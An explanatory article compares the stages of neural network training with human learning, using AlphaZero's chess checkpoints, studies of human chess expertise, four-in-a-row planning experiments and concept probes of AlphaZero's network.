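# Whether neural network training passes through human-like learning stages

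## What a learning stage is, and how chess networks are trained and rated

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights, and training changes those weights in small steps until the function gives better answers. A network learning chess from scratch starts with random weights and therefore plays random moves. In 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI research subsidiary, presented AlphaZero, a program that started this way and saw no human games. After four hours it was outperforming Stockfish, a champion chess engine already well beyond human level. As AlphaZero improved, its strength must have passed through that of a beginner, a club player and a master, but this doesn't show that it played as they do. It might have given pieces away like a beginner, then learned short combinations, then the finer points of pawn structure. Or it might have reached each level of strength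 with a mixture of skills and blunders that no person of that strength has.

Researchers have asked similar questions about Go, language and vision. Chess is a convenient case because playing strength is rated on a numerical scale, people have recorded their games for centuries, and researchers can train a network with or without those records.

### Learning from self-play and from human games

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, built AlphaZero by joining a neural network to a search procedure. The network takes a position and returns a *policy*, which is a probability for each possible move, and a *value*, which is an estimate of the game's outcome on a scale from −1 (loss) through 0 (draw) to +1 (win). The search procedure, Monte Carlo tree search, examines possible continuations before each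 move. Training repeats a cycle:

1. The program plays a game against itself. Before every move it runs 800 simulations, each of which follows one line of play forward from the current position. The simulations favour moves that have a high probability under the policy, that have led to good values so far, and that earlier simulations have seldom tried.
2. The number of times the simulations visited each move gives a new set of probabilities, π. The program chooses its move according to π and carries on until the game ends with a result z.
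3. Gradient descent works out in which direction each weight should move to reduce the network's error, and moves it slightly. The error is l = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖². Here (z − v)² grows as the value v misjudges the result, −Σ π log p grows as the policy p departs from the search probabilities, and c‖θ‖² keeps the weights θ from becoming too large.
4. The program plays its next games with the updated network.

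The cycle works because search improves the choice of move even when the network is poor, since a simulation may reach the reply that wins the queen. So π is usually a little better than p. The network learns to produce directly what the program previously had to search for, and the next search uses the improved network. Silver and colleagues ran 700,000 updates on batches of 4,096 positions, while the program played 44 million games in nine hours. A person who played ten games a day for fifty years would play fewer than 200,000.

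McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, trained the system again to study its development. Their network learned from a store of the latest million positions. At first these all came from random games, which are very poor teaching material, but the network began by learning from them which moves are legal. The researchers saved a copy of the network, called a *checkpoint*, after every 1,000 of its million training steps. Checkpoints let a researcher go back and test the network as it was at earlier points in training, which is impossible with a human player. The step numbers deserve less weight. McGrath and colleagues note that familiar openings would appear at a different step if the program refreshed its game-playing network faster or slower, and they studied only settings that produced strong play.

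Imitation training is simpler. *Neural Networks for Chess* (Klein, 2022) explains that a program can learn from large databases of grandmasters' games or from its own games. To train by imitation, a researcher takes positions from human games and adjusts the weights so that the policy gives more probability to the move the person made, which takes the place of π. Because the network generates no games, its training data don't improve as it does, and it picks up human habits, including bad ones. Maia, a family of networks trained on amateurs' games at particular rating levels, is meant to pick up these habits.

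A program can also use human knowledge without learning from human games. Silver and colleagues describe two earlier programs that did this. KnightCap learned from play but started from piece values set by hand, and Meep started from random weights but judged positions by features that people had designed. AlphaZero was given the rules, an input and output format that fit the board, and a few settings such as a maximum game length. That makes it a much cleaner test of what a learner finds without human help.

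### When improvement comes in stages

A *stage* is a period of training or learning with a particular set of abilities and errors, followed by a comparatively quick change. A player who gets slightly better at everything each week may eventually improve a lot without passing through any stages. Dividing that player's progress into named periods at 1000, 1500 and 2000 rating points would be arbitrary.

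Psychologists have argued over whether development is continuous since Jean Piaget divided the growth of children's thinking into stages. The word "stage" implies some discontinuity, as *Stages in Theory and Experiment. Fuzzy-Structuralism and Piagetian Stages* explains with the example of caterpillar, cocoon and butterfly. Yet Piaget also described how each stage prepares the next and how the later stage takes up the structures of the earlier one, which sounds continuous. Van Der Maas and Molenaar's *Stagewise cognitive development* (1992) proposed tests drawn from catastrophe theory, the mathematics of systems that jump from one state to another while the conditions around them change smoothly. A true stage transition should show up as a spurt in development, increased variance, and test scores that cluster at a low and a high level with few in between. *On the validity of simulating stagewise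 development by means of PDP networks* (1996), by Raijmakers, Van Koten and Molenaar, applied tests of this sort to a small network that was learning to solve balance-scale problems, a standard task for children. It found no evidence of stage transitions in the network, although children seem to show stages on the same task.

Researchers now look mainly for a jump in a measured skill, a change in the typical errors, and an order that stays the same when they repeat the training with a different random seed. The seed is the number that fixes the starting weights and other chance events.

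Jumps are the easiest of these to find and the easiest to misjudge. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains how a pass-or-fail score can make smooth progress look sudden. Suppose a chess puzzle counts as solved only if the network finds five correct moves in a row. If its chance of finding each move rises steadily from 50 to 90 per cent, its chance of solving the puzzle rises from 3 to 59 per cent, mostly near the end. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many sudden abilities reported in large language models were artefacts of this kind.

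Later work has narrowed their claim without overturning it. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports an experiment by Gu and colleagues in which sharp transitions remained under a continuous measure of error, both when the model grew and when the proportions of its training data changed. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, jump together, which is harder to attribute to a scoring rule. The choice of runs can also mislead. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes many models that were trained to add and then tested on longer numbers. At many sizes, the models split into a capable group and an incapable one, depending on the random seed. The choice of seeds can therefore make performance appear either to rise smoothly or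 to jump as model size increases. For the same reason, a jump in a single training run is weak evidence.

A change in typical errors is better evidence, and the clearest example comes from a much simpler task than chess. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained a network to steer a simulated mouse to a piece of cheese on an 11 × 11 grid. The cheese could be anywhere in some episodes and was always in the top-left corner in the rest. At first the mouse moved up or left with equal probability, whatever the position. In many runs it then headed for the corner and took the cheese only if it could reach it on the way. Finally it went straight to the cheese. Performance stayed roughly level for long periods and rose quickly between them, and each plateau had its own characteristic failure. The corner-seeking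 mouse, for example, never reached cheese below it or to its right. To place a checkpoint in a stage, Elliott and colleagues measured how far its policy was from an ideal version of each behaviour. This measure is reasonably objective, but they had to know beforehand which behaviours to look for.

Researchers can also divide training into stages first and look at behaviour afterwards. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this with a small language model in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. They tracked a measure of how freely the weights can vary without affecting the error, and drew a boundary wherever that measure levelled off. Most of the resulting periods matched a recognisable change. The model first learned to predict from pairs of adjacent words or word fragments, then from common longer sequences, and then by continuing patterns that had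 occurred earlier in the same text. Training runs with other random seeds gave similar divisions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats such work as a separate field, developmental interpretability, which studies the training process rather than the finished network.

Repeated runs also help show whether a stage is necessary. Elliott and colleagues used 14 or 15 seeds for each of twelve settings. The corner-seeking stage never appeared in two of the settings, and only some runs went through it in another. Many runs learned to head for the corner before they learned to find the cheese, but a network can learn to find the cheese without that earlier stage.

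### Ratings and policy entropy

Comparing a network with people "of the same strength" requires a scale, and in chess that is the Elo rating. If a player's rating exceeds the opponent's by d points, the expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts 1 and a draw ½. Equal ratings give 0.5, a lead of 200 points gives 0.76 and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. The formula also runs backwards, from results to ratings. In one match that McGrath and colleagues arranged, the checkpoint from step 64,000 won 82.3 per cent of its games against the one from step 32,000 and drew 13.6 per cent. That is a score of 0.891, or a lead of 365 points.

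Only the difference d appears in the formula, so adding 500 points to every rating in a pool leaves the predictions unchanged. A rating of 1500 among checkpoints therefore can't be compared with a rating of 1500 in a chess federation until some player has competed in both pools. Silver and colleagues entered Stockfish in a tournament among AlphaZero's checkpoints and fixed its rating at a published value. This is reasonable for the strongest checkpoints. But a checkpoint at beginner level would lose every game to Stockfish, so its rating depends on a chain of results against other checkpoints. A network trained against itself may be unusually good at beating its own earlier versions, which would distort those ratings.

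Those ratings also depend on playing conditions. They apply to the network with one second of search per move, and the policy alone would get a different rating. The formula for the scale varies between papers too. Silver and colleagues print it with e in place of 10, which, read literally, gives a player with a 400-point lead an expected score of 73 per cent instead of 91. The claim that a network makes mistakes like a 1500-rated player is only as reliable as the link between the network's rating scale and the human player's.

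A rating also gives no information about how a player chooses among moves. One useful measure of that is *policy entropy*, the spread of the policy's probabilities in bits:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

If two possible moves have a probability of 50 per cent each, H is 1 bit. At 90 and 10 per cent it is 0.47, and if one move has all the probability it is 0. White has twenty possible first moves, so an untrained network that weighs them equally has an entropy of 4.32 bits there. Falling entropy means that the policy has narrowed, but not necessarily that it has improved, because a network that puts all its probability on a blunder also has an entropy of 0. McGrath and colleagues point out that a search with a fixed budget can look further ahead once the policy has discarded the least promising moves.

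### Degrees of resemblance and their possible causes

"Human-like" can mean several things. The weakest claim is that a network and a person share an *order of acquisition*, meaning they master the same skills in the same sequence. McGrath and colleagues make this kind of claim when they report that AlphaZero's value came to reflect material, the worth of the pieces on the board, before king safety, and note that beginners also start with material. A stronger claim is that the network makes the same errors as people of equal strength, and establishing this requires comparing their moves position by position. The strongest claim is that networks and people move from one stage to the next by the same mechanism. A child may stop losing the queen after one bad game and a word from a teacher, whereas gradient descent makes a great many small corrections to reach the same result. Two learners could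 therefore acquire skills in the same order, and even make the same errors, while learning in entirely different ways.

The comparison also depends on whether human learning means one person's learning or the history of a game's theory, two different processes that writers easily confuse. A beginner hears on the first day that a rook is worth about five pawns, and can memorise openings that took generations to work out. Many players developed the theory over time, and its records come largely from people who already played well. McGrath and colleagues made both comparisons. They found that AlphaZero's early attention to material resembles a beginner's, but that its openings did not follow the path human openings took over the past five centuries.

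Where a resemblance exists, it may have any of three causes. The network may have copied it from human data (*imitation*). The resemblance may reflect a general tendency of *optimisation* to find simple solutions before complicated ones, whatever the subject. There is some theory behind this idea. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) contrasts regular statistical models, which converge smoothly on one answer as data accumulate, with neural networks, which can move through several qualitatively different ones. Or the resemblance may come from the *structure of the task* that both learners face. Knowing an opening is of little use to a player, human or program, who cannot tell that a knight is worth more than a pawn. McGrath and colleagues raise this possibility when they ask whether chess has a natural progression of knowledge specific to the game.

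These causes lead to different expectations when a researcher changes the training:

| Cause | Without human data | With another random seed | With another mix of training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | The resemblance fades or disappears | Much the same, since the human games are the same | Abilities and errors follow whichever players supplied the games |
| Optimisation | An order from simple to complex remains, though it need not be the human one | Broadly the same order, with differences in timing | The order can change, because different patterns are now common or simple |
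| Task structure | The human order remains | Skills that depend on others still come after them | Timing shifts, but the dependencies hold |

Removing human data is the decisive test for imitation. AlphaZero is important here because it learned without human games, so it cannot have copied any human-like order from them. Changing the seed does little to separate optimisation from task structure, because we would expect a fairly stable order from either. Changing the mix of data separates them better. In the mouse experiment, the corner-seeking stage depended on how often the cheese was in the corner. Elliott and colleagues expect no such stage when the cheese is equally likely to be anywhere, and when it is always in the corner, the network never learns to look elsewhere. The stage therefore depended more on the choice of training episodes than on the problem of finding cheese.

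The same test is harder to run on self-play, because the program's own moves determine which positions it learns from, and those positions change as it improves. Even a clear result might not fully separate the two causes, since which solutions are simple for the optimiser depends on the game.

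## People and networks learning the same board game

No record of a person learning chess is as complete as a network's checkpoints. Psychologists have studied chess players since the 1940s, mostly by comparing weak players with strong ones. Studies that follow the same players for years record little beyond their ratings and how they practise. Four-in-a-row, a smaller game, allows a closer comparison of human and network learning because related teams have used similar tools to measure both people and networks.

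### What studies of chess players have measured

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players of different strengths to think aloud as they chose a move, and published his results in 1946. According to the psychologist Fernand Gobet, de Groot's main finding was that stronger players did not search deeper or examine more positions. But they had better memories for chess. Masters could rebuild most of a position from a real game after looking at it for a few seconds, while weaker players could not.

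Chase and Simon, in *Perception in Chess* (1973), explained this with *chunks*, familiar groups of pieces that a player remembers as a unit. They proposed that each chunk also brings possible moves to mind, so a master can find a good move with only a modest amount of search. The policy in AlphaZero does something similar. Their experiment tested only one master, who was out of practice, one expert and one weaker tournament player. A later experiment that included people who did not play chess found clear differences between the chunks of players and non-players. It also found that, among rated players, the largest chunks grew with skill.

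Chunks seem to come from chess experience rather than from a better general memory. Schneider (1993) describes a study by Chi that compared six child experts, ten years old on average, with six adult novices. The children remembered chess positions better, with more chunks and more pieces in each. The adults did better on general short-term memory, as adults usually do, but with so few people that difference was not statistically significant.

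De Groot's result about search has held up less well. When Guillermo Campitelli and Gobet gave players much more complicated positions, the stronger players searched deeper and examined more positions, with some counts ten times higher than in earlier work. Campitelli and Gobet concluded that experts adapt their search to the position. Measurements of planning depth, in people or in network checkpoints, are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which positions were used.

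All these studies compare different people, so they are weak evidence about the order in which players learn skills. Suppose that club players are good at short combinations and masters are good at both combinations and pawn structure. This would show that players learn combinations first only if the masters once played like today's club players. The masters may have started younger, had better teachers or learned the two skills together. Players who gave up at club level are also missing from the group of masters. If even the weakest players in a study already have both skills, the comparison can't show which came first.

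Following the same people removes some of these problems. Nautilus' *Scientists Analyzed 24,000 Chess Matches to Understand Cognition* reports on researchers who observed individual players repeatedly, so they could separate the effect of age from lasting differences between people. Performance rose and then fell over a lifetime, but it also improved over the twentieth century. Comparing a twenty-year-old player with a sixty-year-old would have mixed the effect of age with that improvement.

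Other researchers have looked for what makes players improve. For *The role of practice in chess* (2008), 104 players reported how they had trained, and archives supplied earlier ratings for some. Skill correlated strongly with hours of practice, and practice with others predicted high-level performance better than solitary practice did. Meireles, Mendes-Neves and Mendes-Moreira followed about 820 online players through roughly a million games over three years and tried to identify the fast learners from their habits, such as how they spread out their practice and how strong their opponents were. *Not All Practice Is Created Equal* (2026) uses records of more than 40,000 players to address a dispute about how much deliberate practice matters.

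These studies measure how quickly people improve, but a rating can't show which skill produced the improvement. A player may gain 100 points by learning endgames or by no longer leaving pieces undefended. Average ratings also can't show whether people learn in stages. They typically rise fast at first and then level off, approaching a ceiling after about 750 tournament games, but individual players could still improve in sudden jumps. If a hundred players each gained 200 points in a single week, but all in different weeks, their average would rise gradually. To find the order in which people learn skills, researchers need to follow the same people and measure several skills separately.

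### How people improve at four-in-a-row

*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) uses a game that is new to most people. Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row, in any direction, wins. The rules take a minute to learn, but the game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ possible unfinished positions, so players have plenty of room to plan ahead. It is still simple enough for a model to predict people's moves.

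Nobody can observe planning directly, so the researchers inferred it from the moves. They built a model that plays by looking ahead, then adjusted its settings until it played as much as possible like a particular person. The model judges a position by the difference

V = Σ wᵢ φᵢ(own) − Σ wᵢ φᵢ(opponent).

Each φᵢ measures a feature of one side's pieces and each wᵢ is the weight the player gives that feature. There are five features: closeness to the centre, two connected pieces, two unconnected pieces on the same line, three in a row and four in a row. The full model also changes the weights according to whose turn it is, and adds random noise to every evaluation. It chooses a move as follows:

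1. It overlooks some features. Each feature at each place on the board has a probability δ of dropping out for the whole of that move, which imitates a lapse of attention.
2. It starts from the current position, considers every legal move and evaluates the results. It discards any move whose value is more than a threshold θ below the best.
3. It goes to the end of the line that now looks best for both sides and repeats the process there. The new values pass back up the line, on the assumption that each side will choose what is best for itself, and this may make a different line look best.
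4. After each round it stops with probability γ. A smaller γ therefore means more rounds of search on average.
5. It plays the move with the highest value. Occasionally it ignores all this and plays at random.

Van Opheusden and colleagues reduced the ten fitted settings to three measures. *Planning depth* is the length of the line that looks best when the search ends, counting each side's moves separately. They averaged it over the same 5,482 positions from human games for every player. The *feature drop rate* is δ. *Heuristic quality* is the correlation between V, transformed to compress extreme values, and the result of the position with perfect play. They found that result by running the search for up to 200,000 rounds without noise or discarded moves, and counted the few positions it could not settle as draws.

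The model describes how people play fairly well, though far from completely. In games between people, it predicted 40.8 per cent of the moves not used to fit it. The size of its search tree correlated with people's response times (0.35), and the squares its search covered correlated with where people looked (0.54). When 30 observers watched short sequences of moves and judged whether people or the model had played them, they were right 55.4 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

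In the learning experiment, 30 people played against computer opponents in five sessions, never more than two days apart. Their Elo ratings rose by about 22 points a session. Planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move a session, the feature drop rate fell, and heuristic quality fell slightly. Of the 90-point gain between the first and last sessions, van Opheusden and colleagues attributed 36 points to deeper planning and 46 to better attention, and estimated that the poorer heuristic lost players about 7. The uncertainties are large (the total gain is 90 ± 26), so it isn't clear that attention mattered more than planning.

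The researchers also analyzed a much larger set of games, from 1,000 people who had each played at least 100 games of a version of four-in-a-row on a mobile app. Depth again rose with experience and the feature drop rate again fell, but this time heuristic quality also improved. The app users had started with a worse heuristic than the laboratory participants (0.48 against 0.53), so they had more to learn. The laboratory participants may already have been near the limit of what this measure can detect.

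In a separate experiment, people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds for each move. With more time they planned deeper but did not play any better. In the model, a higher feature drop rate at the longest time limit cancelled the benefit of the extra search. A network or a person could therefore plan deeper over time without playing better.

These experiments follow the same people over time and separate the components of their skill, which ratings alone can't do, but they provide no evidence of stages. Van Opheusden and colleagues fitted straight lines to changes over five sessions or five blocks of 20 games, and did not look for sudden transitions in individual players. There is also no clear order of acquisition, since the app's users improved in attention, evaluation and planning over the same 100 games.

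### Networks on the same board

Van Opheusden and colleagues suggested AlphaZero as a promising model of how people learn the game, because it combines learning from experience with planning during play. *Comparing Machine and Human Learning in a Planning Task of Intermediate Complexity* (Zheng, Lin, Topping and Ma, 2022) had already compared AlphaZero's learning with people's. Wei Ji Ma worked on both studies, and the human side of the comparison came from an earlier version of van Opheusden and colleagues' research (van Opheusden, Galbiati and colleagues, 2021).

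Zheng and colleagues trained 13 AlphaZero-type networks on four-in-a-row and saved 497 agents, each built from one checkpoint. They rated the agents with a round-robin tournament, in which every agent plays every other, for a total of more than 123,000 pairings. This gives sounder ratings than playing each checkpoint only against its neighbours.

They then measured three things in each agent:

- *Value quality* is how well the network's estimate of the outcome agrees with the result under perfect play. It corresponds to heuristic quality in the human model.
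- *Policy quality* is how far the network's move probabilities favour good moves before any search.
- *Planning depth* is how many moves ahead the agent looks in the tree that it builds by Monte Carlo tree search. It depends on the policy, the value and the number of simulations together, so it belongs to the whole agent and not to the network alone.

Policy quality, planning depth and value quality all rose during training. Zheng and colleagues fitted a regression to predict each agent's Elo rating, which measures playing strength, from a weighted sum of the three. The weights were 0.92 for policy quality, 0.09 for planning depth and −0.03 for value quality. On these figures, once an agent's policy quality is known, its planning depth adds a little to the prediction and its value quality adds almost nothing.

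The value may contribute to playing strength even if its regression weight is small. A regression weight shows how ratings differ between agents that differ in one measure and are equal in the others. Training seldom produces such agents, because a network with a much better value nearly always has a much better policy too. When two measures rise together, the regression can assign most of the weight to the one that follows Elo more closely, even if both contribute. The 497 agents also come from only 13 networks, about 38 from each, so they provide much less independent evidence than 497 separately trained networks would.

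Zheng and colleagues therefore changed the agents directly. They varied the size of the search, which alters planning depth while the network stays the same. They also swapped the agents' policy or value functions, for example to combine a mature policy with an immature value function. Any change in playing strength must then come from the part they changed. These interventions showed that planning depth and value quality contribute to strength, but policy quality contributes most.

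Swapping parts measures how much the value helps a finished agent choose moves, but not how much it helped the policy improve during training. The policy learns from a search that the value helps guide, so by the end of training the policy may already contain much of what the value supplied.

The slightly negative weight for value quality and the human result, in which the change in the heuristic lost people a few points, probably have different causes. In the laboratory, people's evaluations barely changed, so they could not have accounted for much improvement. The networks' evaluations improved a great deal, but in step with their policies, which can also produce a near-zero contribution.

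### Two ways to look further ahead

Planning depth rose in both people and networks. This is the clearest similarity between them, but the increase seems to come from different sources. The networks ran a fixed number of simulations per move throughout training. As the entropy of their policy fell, they concentrated those simulations on fewer moves and so planned further ahead.

A rough calculation shows how strong this effect can be. With b plausible moves at each turn there are bᵈ different lines of d moves. A search that can examine N lines, spread evenly, therefore reaches a depth of about log N / log b. A policy with an entropy of H bits spreads its probability about as widely as one that chooses evenly among 2ᴴ moves, so

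d ≈ log₂ N / H.

AlphaZero used N = 800 simulations for each move in chess. With that many simulations on an empty 36-square four-in-a-row board, an untrained policy that weighs all squares equally has an entropy of 5.2 bits, and the search reaches a depth of about 1.9 moves. When the policy has narrowed to the equivalent of four moves, the entropy is 2 bits and the depth is about 4.8. When it has narrowed to the equivalent of two, the entropy is 1 bit and the depth is about 9.6. These numbers only illustrate how depth depends on entropy, because a real tree search does not spread itself evenly and entropy changes from one position to the next. The extra depth also doesn't help if the policy has narrowed to bad moves.

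The model of human play evaluates the result of every legal move and then discards the poor ones, without a policy to narrow the options first. Its planning depth depends mostly on the stopping probability γ (a correlation of −0.87) and only slightly on the threshold for discarding moves (−0.21). Van Opheusden and colleagues report that practice increases depth, which under this model means that people carry out more rounds of search.

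| | People in the laboratory | Users of the app | AlphaZero-type networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Fairly good evaluation | Poorer evaluation | Random weights |
| Planning depth | Rose | Rose | Rose |
| Quality of evaluation | Fell slightly | Rose | Rose |
| Lapses of attention | Fell | Fell | No corresponding measure |
| Quality of moves before search | Not in the model | Not in the model | Rose |
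| Source of greater depth | More search, according to the model | More search, according to the model | A narrower policy |

But the human explanation follows partly from how the researchers built the model. If practice teaches people to notice three promising squares and ignore the rest, as Chase and Simon's account of chess would predict, they could follow each line further with the same effort. A model without a policy cannot directly represent this, so the same moves might appear in it as the product of a longer search.

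Response times don't show why the participants' estimated search depth rose with practice, even as they played faster. Van Opheusden and colleagues propose that practice helps people see the important features more clearly, so they can evaluate more positions in the same time. A memory experiment gives this some support, because experienced players rebuilt positions more accurately than novices. In one example, 84 per cent of the experienced players correctly restored a row of three, compared with 42 per cent of the novices. But a player who had learned to ignore bad moves would also search deeper in less time, and might remember rows of three just as well.

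Van Opheusden and colleagues checked their result against 22 variants of the model. Stronger players planned deeper in every variant where the comparison applied, so the result doesn't depend on the exact set of features or the rule for discarding moves. But none of the variants they describe includes a policy that people learn separately from their evaluation, which the network results suggest is possible. It is fairly safe to say that practised players behave as if they look further ahead, though how they do it is much less certain.

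Later work has kept both possibilities open. *Searching for answers* (2023), a commentary on the human study, places it in the old debate over whether expertise comes mostly from recognising patterns or from looking ahead. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026), in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, review the research and describe tree search as the dominant way to model human planning. They also show that it can be hard to infer a mental process from choices. Some researchers have argued that what looks like planning in a well-known task with only two successive decisions could come from sophisticated habits, while others have argued that apparent habits could come from planning with a mistaken picture of the task. Habit and planning can look alike in many more ways in four-in-a-row.

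Some of the theories in that review describe human learning in terms closer to how AlphaZero works. In one, called plan-until-habit, a person searches a few steps ahead and then relies on values remembered from experience to judge what lies beyond. This accounts for a gradual shift from deliberate planning to habit during training. Kuperwajs and colleagues also discuss the idea that people can form habits from the results of planning as well as from real outcomes, much as AlphaZero's policy learns from its search. If people learn four-in-a-row this way, their learning mechanisms are more like AlphaZero's than the fitted model suggests.

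To help separate the explanations, researchers could show people a position too briefly for them to search it, ask for a move at once, and repeat the test after each practice session. If the quick choices improved and settled on fewer squares, people would be developing something like a policy. If they stayed the same while slower choices improved, more or faster search would be the better explanation.

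Even then, the two learners would not have started from the same place. An untrained network has not learned that three in a row is better than two, just as AlphaZero has to learn from its own games that material matters in chess. Adults have experience of noughts and crosses and similar games, and they can judge whether an unfamiliar game of this kind will be fair or fun after thinking about its rules for a minute. The laboratory participants' fairly good evaluations in their first session fit this. These people had therefore learned much of what a network learns early in training before the experiment, and the study did not record the order in which they learned it.

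Data from younger players might fill in part of that record. In *Distinct developmental trajectories in the cognitive components of complex planning*, Ma, Phaneuf and colleagues fitted a model to how people aged 8 to 25 played the same game. But they compared people of different ages, so their results combine the effects of growing up with those of experience. Even an eight-year-old has also played games before.

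## Which chess concepts AlphaZero's network encodes as training proceeds

Checkpoints saved during AlphaZero's training record the early learning that experiments on adults miss. McGrath and colleagues used them to find out when the network begins to represent concepts that chess players have names for, such as material and king safety. They released a preprint in 2021 and published a revised version in the journal *PNAS* in 2022. In both versions, they report that the network represents material before king safety, but they give different timings for the changes. They describe the order as "consistent with initial human learning" only in the preprint.

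### From a chess position to a probe's score

The network takes in the current position, some of the positions before it and details such as castling rights, all coded as numbers. These pass through 20 residual blocks. Each block works out a correction and adds it to the numbers it received:

z_{d+1} = z_d + f_d(z_d).

Here z_d stands for the *activations* at depth d, the numbers the network has calculated by that point, and z₀ is the raw input. Two small networks then turn the last activations, z₂₀, into the policy and the value.

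Training ran for a million steps. Every 1,000 steps, the newest network took over playing the training games, and training used at most 30 positions from each game. McGrath and colleagues also cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each correction to the weights, tenfold after 100,000, 300,000, 500,000 and 700,000 steps. Such a cut can quickly change a network's behaviour for reasons unrelated to chess, so a change soon after a cut may not reflect new chess knowledge.

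McGrath and colleagues define a *concept* as any function c(z₀) that takes a position and returns a number. For example, a concept might return 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise, or give a graded score for how freely the pieces can move. They took some concepts from the handwritten evaluation function of the chess engine Stockfish 8 and wrote 116 more themselves. The positions came from 100,000 human games in the ChessBase archive, which they used only for testing.

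A *probe* is a simple model that tries to work out the concept from the activations. In this study it is a weighted sum, g(z_d) = w·z_d + b, and for yes-or-no concepts a further function squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. McGrath and colleagues chose the weights w to minimise

average of (g(z_d) − c(z₀))² + λ Σ|wᵢ|.

The left-hand term penalises wrong answers, and the right-hand term penalises large weights and pushes most of them to zero, so the probe relies on few activations.

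Take the concept "the player to move is in check". White's king is on e1, a black rook is on e8 and the squares between them are empty, so c = 1. If a white bishop stood on e2, c would be 0. The procedure is then:

1. Label many such positions, half with a check and half without.
2. Run them through one checkpoint, say the one from step 64,000, and record the activations after one block, say the tenth.
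3. Fit the probe on these activations. The network's own weights stay fixed.
4. Test the probe on positions it hasn't seen. Guessing would be right half the time, so the score is rescaled accuracy, 2a − 1. A probe that is right on 95 per cent of positions scores 0.9.
5. Start again with a new probe for every other block and checkpoint.

Graded concepts get an r² score instead:

r² = 1 − Σ(c − g)² / Σ(c − c̄)²,

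where c̄ is the average value of the concept. Suppose that the true material balance in four positions is +3, −1, 0 and +2 pawns, and the probe is wrong by half a pawn each time. The squared errors add up to 1 and the squared distances from the average to 10, so r² is 0.9. A probe that always gave the average would score 0.

The scores for each concept form a grid, with depth along one side and training steps along the other, which McGrath and colleagues call a what–when–where plot. Two edges of the grid serve as controls. At depth 0 the probe's input is the raw board, and at step 0 it is the activations of an untrained network. If the score is low at both edges and high in the middle, training must have made the difference. The researchers also gave the probes random labels to predict, and the scores were zero everywhere, so the probes weren't succeeding by memorising their examples.

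The raw-board control also shows how to interpret probe scores. The position already determines whether White is in check, so the network can only rearrange that information, not add to it. A weighted sum of the raw board can't recognise a check reliably, because it must give the rook on e8 the same weight wherever the king stands. If a weighted sum of the activations can, the network has computed how the rook relates to the king and to whatever stands between them. But a probe can count rooks directly from the raw board by summing over squares. High probe scores for piece counts are therefore no evidence that the network has learned anything, and the claim that it grasps material early needs other evidence.

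### When the concepts become readable

For many concepts, scores stay low at every depth until about step 32,000, about 3 per cent of the way through training, and then climb quickly. According to the preprint, the r² for Stockfish 8's total score, its overall evaluation of a position, had passed 0.75 by step 64,000.

In the trained network, the scores typically rise over the early blocks and level off by about the tenth. McGrath and colleagues infer that the later blocks either choose moves or compute things that aren't on their list of concepts. The score for "the opponent threatens mate in one" is one exception. It keeps rising through the network, which suggests that later blocks help look a move ahead.

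McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where a probe for Stockfish's total score was most inaccurate. In twelve of them the probe's score was much more favourable to White than Stockfish's, and in all twelve White could take Black's queen as part of an exchange. Stockfish's formula can ignore this because its search follows exchanges to the end. AlphaZero's search may stop partway through an exchange, so the network's own evaluation has to take some account of the moves that follow. These differences counted as errors even though the information the probe found in the network was arguably better than the Stockfish score it was meant to match.

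A concept can also become harder to detect in the network later in training. As AlphaZero grew stronger, its activations matched Stockfish's measure of threats more closely at first and then less closely. Material became harder to read from the later blocks after about 100,000 steps, probably because AlphaZero had combined it with other considerations and no longer needed it as a separate quantity near the output. A probe may therefore detect a beginner's concept less well because the network has learned to use it in a more advanced way.

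The choice of checkpoints exaggerates how sudden the rise at 32,000 steps was, which makes it look like the start of a new stage. In both versions, the checkpoints mostly double, going from 16,000 to 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 steps. A score that grew at a steady rate from step 20,000 to step 70,000 would be at zero at 16,000, a quarter of the way up at 32,000, nearly nine-tenths at 64,000 and complete at 128,000. On an axis where each doubling takes up the same space, this would look like a jump. McGrath and colleagues saved a network every 1,000 steps, so a finer plot of the period from 16,000 to 64,000 could show how abrupt the change was.

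A cut in the learning rate can't explain the earlier change, because the first cut came at step 100,000. Information about material began to fade from the later blocks around that step, and the cut may have contributed.

### What the value output depends on

A probe shows that a concept can be read from the activations, but the network may make no use of it. McGrath and colleagues therefore ran a separate analysis in the other direction. They took the concepts as inputs and tried to predict the network's value output:

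v̂ = tanh(w·c + b).

The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1, the same range as the value. If material has a large weight in w, the network gives higher values to positions with more material.

The first analysis used only piece counts. Suppose the fitted weights were 0.2 for a pawn, 0.6 for a knight and 1.0 for a rook. A player with an extra rook and one knight fewer would get a score of tanh(1.0 − 0.6), or 0.38, a clear advantage. Dividing each weight by the pawn's gives the familiar values of 1, 3 and 5. In the real fit, the values came close to the conventional ones by about 128,000 training steps. Earlier values are hard to interpret, because dividing by the pawn's weight gives erratic results while that weight is still near zero.

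They then used six of Stockfish's broader concepts, rescaled so that their weights are comparable. Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, explain how Stockfish calculates them. *Material* adds up the pieces, with some adjustment for where they stand. *Imbalance* gives a bonus for certain combinations, especially the two bishops. *Mobility* counts the safe squares that pieces can move to, and *space* counts the secure squares in the centre. *Threats* includes attacks on the opponent's weak points, and *king safety* covers threats to the king.

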